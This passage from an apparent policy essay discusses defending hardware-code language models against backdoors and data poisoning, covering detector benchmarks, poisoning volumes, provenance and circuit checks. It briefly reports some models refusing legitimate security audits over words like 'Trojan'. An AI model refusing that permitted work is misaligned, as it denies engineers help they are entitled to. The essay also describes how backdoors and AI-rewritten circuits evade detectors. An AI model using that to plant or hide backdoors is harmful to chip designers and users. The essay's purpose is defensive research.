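R(B) may underestimate the danger, because the testers may have missed a better attack, but a company can still compare it with the budgets of the attackers it expects to face. A defence that withstands attacks costing up to $1 million is far more useful than one that fails at $1,000, even if both eventually fail.

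Banerjee and Aarne would classify the detailed results and share only anonymous lessons among the participating companies. Secrecy would deny real attackers a guide but leave universities and small chip companies with little to learn from. Testers could publish R(B) and keep the attacks private, which would help outsiders choose a defence without showing anyone how to break it.

### Secret tests with several kinds of backdoor

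TrojAI shows how hard it is to build a test that measures whether detectors will work outside it. The test models were secret, but the detectors still overfit to each round. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well with a new model design or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

The choice of backdoors also affected the results. One round on language models included only backdoors with an attack success rate (ASR) above 95 per cent, and the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. When evaluators ran these detectors on models whose backdoors worked less often, the results varied widely and at worst were roughly as good as guessing. That comparison used only 12 models, and weaker backdoors are not always harder to find. In an earlier question-answering round, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than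 0.05.

The performance of linear probes, which read a model's internal activity, also depended on how the evaluators built the poisoned examples. A single change in that method lowered the probes' average ROC-AUC from 0.998 to 0.865. A test with only one version of each backdoor would not have revealed this difference.

Researchers have begun to share tests for language models. *LoRAScan* (2026) evaluates a detector on 75 adapters from BackdoorLLM, a public collection. The adapters cover five attacks, five model families and three behaviours. The paper also compares its method with ONION and ConfGuard on this collection, which is fairer than comparing results from unrelated experiments. But because the attacks are public, developers can adjust their detectors to suit them. And none of the three behaviours (compliance with harmful requests, negative writing and unnecessary refusals) resembles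 a subtle flaw in code.

That omission matters because detectors seem to have more trouble with varied outputs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to produce insecure code. A shared test for chip designers should include models that write hardware code, and should cover both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. It also needs clean models trained with many different settings, so that a detector cannot succeed by recognising unusual training.

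The results should show how well a defence works against the hardest kind of backdoor. For example, an average over dirty-label and clean-label attacks would hide BEEAR's failure against the clean-label ones.

One objection is that any successful benchmark becomes less reliable with use. Developers learn a little about the secret models from each score, and after enough submissions they can raise their scores without improving their detectors. Knechtel and colleagues recommend replacing fixed tests of hardware code with private ones that software continually renews, so that models cannot memorise the answers. The same approach would help with backdoors, but it takes more work because each new test requires newly poisoned models. TrojAI's evaluators found it harder to produce enough good clean and poisoned models as the models grew larger.

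Fresh tests could still differ too much from real use. DARPA lists this as a research challenge for AI agents, noting that results from fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict how agents perform in practice, and that capable agents may recognise a test. For backdoors, evaluators could usefully change the models and attacks between rounds and check whether a detector's ranking in one round predicts its ranking in the next.

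Shared tests also show which defences make different mistakes. TrojAI's evaluators found that combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team. Researchers can find such combinations only if teams let others run their detectors.

### Reports from companies that use defences

Companies could provide some of the missing evidence without new experiments. A useful report would state how many models or prompts a company checked, how many alarms it investigated, how many were real and what the work cost. If the company stopped using a defence, explaining why would help others avoid the same problem. Even if the company found no backdoors, its report would be informative if it included the detection rate and the number of models examined.

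Most public reports, including one by Minnich and colleagues in November 2026, have focused on possible attacks. Banerjee and Aarne want a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies would exchange incident reports and warnings. The White House has already proposed such a centre for critical infrastructure that uses AI, and Banerjee and Aarne would extend it to the companies that develop the models. They also want explicit legal protection for this exchange, because competition law may not let rival companies share details of attacks such as data poisoning.

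The listed members do not include chip designers or universities, so a company that runs a small Verilog model would benefit only if the centre shared its lessons with non-members. Confidential reports would also do little to correct the public record, where a defence can still look promising after several companies have quietly abandoned it.

Researchers can also publish negative results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports an outside test of Microsoft's scanner in which only one freely generated text was related to the backdoor. A different way of scoring the texts ranked it second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Publishing the failure gave other researchers a possible improvement to pursue.

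### Records of where training data come from

Developers cannot rely on filters alone to keep poison out of very large datasets. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which they put at about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poison, an attacker needs a thousand times as much:

287,000 / (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

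A model with 5 trillion parameters might train on 100 trillion tokens, so 250,000 poisoned documents would still make up only 0.00029 per cent of the data. This assumes that 250 documents getting past the filter would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments. The percentage also understates what the filter achieves, because an attacker would have much more work to do, and be more likely to be noticed, placing 250,000 documents instead of 250. The filter's mistakes may be the larger problem. If it wrongly removed 1 per cent of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

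Developers can also keep provenance records, which list each data item's source, collection date and every later change. For text written by an AI system, the record also identifies the system. When somebody finds suspicious behaviour, investigators can use these records to look for the examples responsible. Banerjee and Aarne think this search is easier than finding all poison in advance, because investigators know what they are looking for and there may be few truly dangerous behaviours.

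DARPA wants such records to cover a system's whole history, including code and data produced by other AI systems. Its suggestions include cryptographic signatures, reproducible training, and tests that compare a model's behaviour before and after each update. These would let a customer confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer released, and see what has changed since the last version.

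A complete record of training would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the model's weights at every training step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. For example, a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would require 1.4 million gigabytes for the weights alone. Training also seldom gives exactly the same result twice, so an auditor who repeated it and got different weights could not conclude that anyone had tampered with the originals.

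Even a perfect record would not prove that the data was harmless, so defenders also need datasets that people have checked, such as the trusted Verilog examples that RTLGuard requires. Yang and colleagues found 34 training datasets in their review of Verilog generation, but a dataset good enough for training may not be safe enough to serve as a reference. Several companies or universities could share the cost of maintaining a smaller collection, with known authors and formal checks of the designs. Attackers would have a strong reason to target this collection, so its maintainers would need to record and review every change.

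### Checks on the circuit itself

A chip company can also reduce its dependence on backdoor defences by checking the code the model writes. Yang and colleagues describe several levels of checking in research on Verilog generation, from compiling the code, to simulating it with a testbench, to formally proving that it matches a reference design.

Researchers are building tools that make formal methods easier to use with language models. Knechtel and colleagues describe VeriThoughts, which uses formal verification to check whether a model's answers are consistent. Another method has a model write logical formulas, which software then turns into a circuit that is guaranteed to match them. This prevents mistakes in the conversion, but a backdoored model could still write a malicious formula, which the software would turn into a malicious circuit.

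A second model could help when a company has no trusted reference for a formal check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees could use models from different developers to check each other's work. Chip designers could similarly have two unrelated models write the same circuit and compare the results with an equivalence checker. A difference would show engineers where to look, though not which version was wrong. The method would fail if both models were trained on the same poisoned data, and it would not reveal a leak that left every output correct.

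Other tools look for weaknesses directly. Knechtel and colleagues report that one detector of known types of hardware weakness had a precision of 89 per cent, so about one alarm in nine was false, and identified the faulty line with 96 per cent accuracy. Such a tool could save engineers much time, but success with common design mistakes does not show that it would find a deliberately hidden Trojan.

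Inspection can continue after synthesis, the step in which software turns RTL code into a network of logic gates. This network is closer than the RTL code to what the factory will build. The tool NetlistWhisperer examines it for places where the chip's power use could reveal secret information, a task that traditionally requires exhaustive simulation. An equivalence check at this stage can confirm that synthesis has not changed the design's function, but it would not detect a Trojan already in the RTL code.

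These detectors need adaptive tests as much as backdoor defences do. Knechtel and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI system rewrote parts of circuits and got them past piracy detectors in 90 per cent of cases. Some general-purpose models also hinder defenders by refusing legitimate security audits when a request contains words such as "Trojan".

Researchers should measure the checks together as well as one at a time. If three checks each miss 20 per cent of Trojans, only 0.8 per cent get past all three when the checks' mistakes are independent (0.2³), but 20 per cent do when they all miss the same ones. Testing the checks on a shared collection of secret designs, some with Trojans and some without, would show which figure is closer. Yang, Hu and colleagues have released their code, trained models and datasets, which provide some of the material for backdoor tests.

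### Paying for defence without rewarding weak papers

All this would cost money and slow developers down. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of the security measures they propose reduce productivity and that companies will avoid them unless they become easier to use. Skilled people are also scarce, since few workers understand both cybersecurity and machine learning, as The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* points out. Banerjee and Aarne suggest part-time posts for research managers and placements of 6 to 12 months for company researchers, so that government programmes can use experts who would not leave their jobs.

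Another objection is that more money for defence could produce more weak defences. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 per cent accuracy and no false positives on one backdoored model, and calls its detector "production-ready". A company would need to know how the detector performs on other models, larger sets of responses and backdoors that insert flaws into code before relying on it, but the paper leaves those tests to future work.

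Funders could reduce this problem by paying for independent tests of existing defences as well as for the development of new defences. Conferences could value such tests as highly as new methods, even when the results are negative. They could also expect defence papers to report the hardest kind of backdoor tested, and researchers to choose all settings without knowing the trigger. Similarly, they could expect attack papers to state which defence or belief the attack refutes.

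Several security conferences, including USENIX Security, already run artefact evaluation, in which volunteers check the code and data behind accepted papers. This makes it easier for others to test a defence but does not guarantee that the original test was sound. For example, rerunning the faulty evaluation code that Carlini corrected would only have reproduced the error. Reviewers of backdoor papers would also need the poisoned models, and conferences could limit access to people who are testing defences.

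Standards carry a similar risk, because a company may treat compliance as proof of safety. According to The Cipher Brief, NIST researchers wrote in 2024 that "available defenses currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". Banerjee and Aarne would therefore introduce their three levels of protection gradually, and leave the highest until the technology for it is ready. NIST could already ask developers to control who may change training data, keep records and verify the weights they release. Requiring a particular backdoor scanner would be premature until independent testers have established which backdoors it misses.
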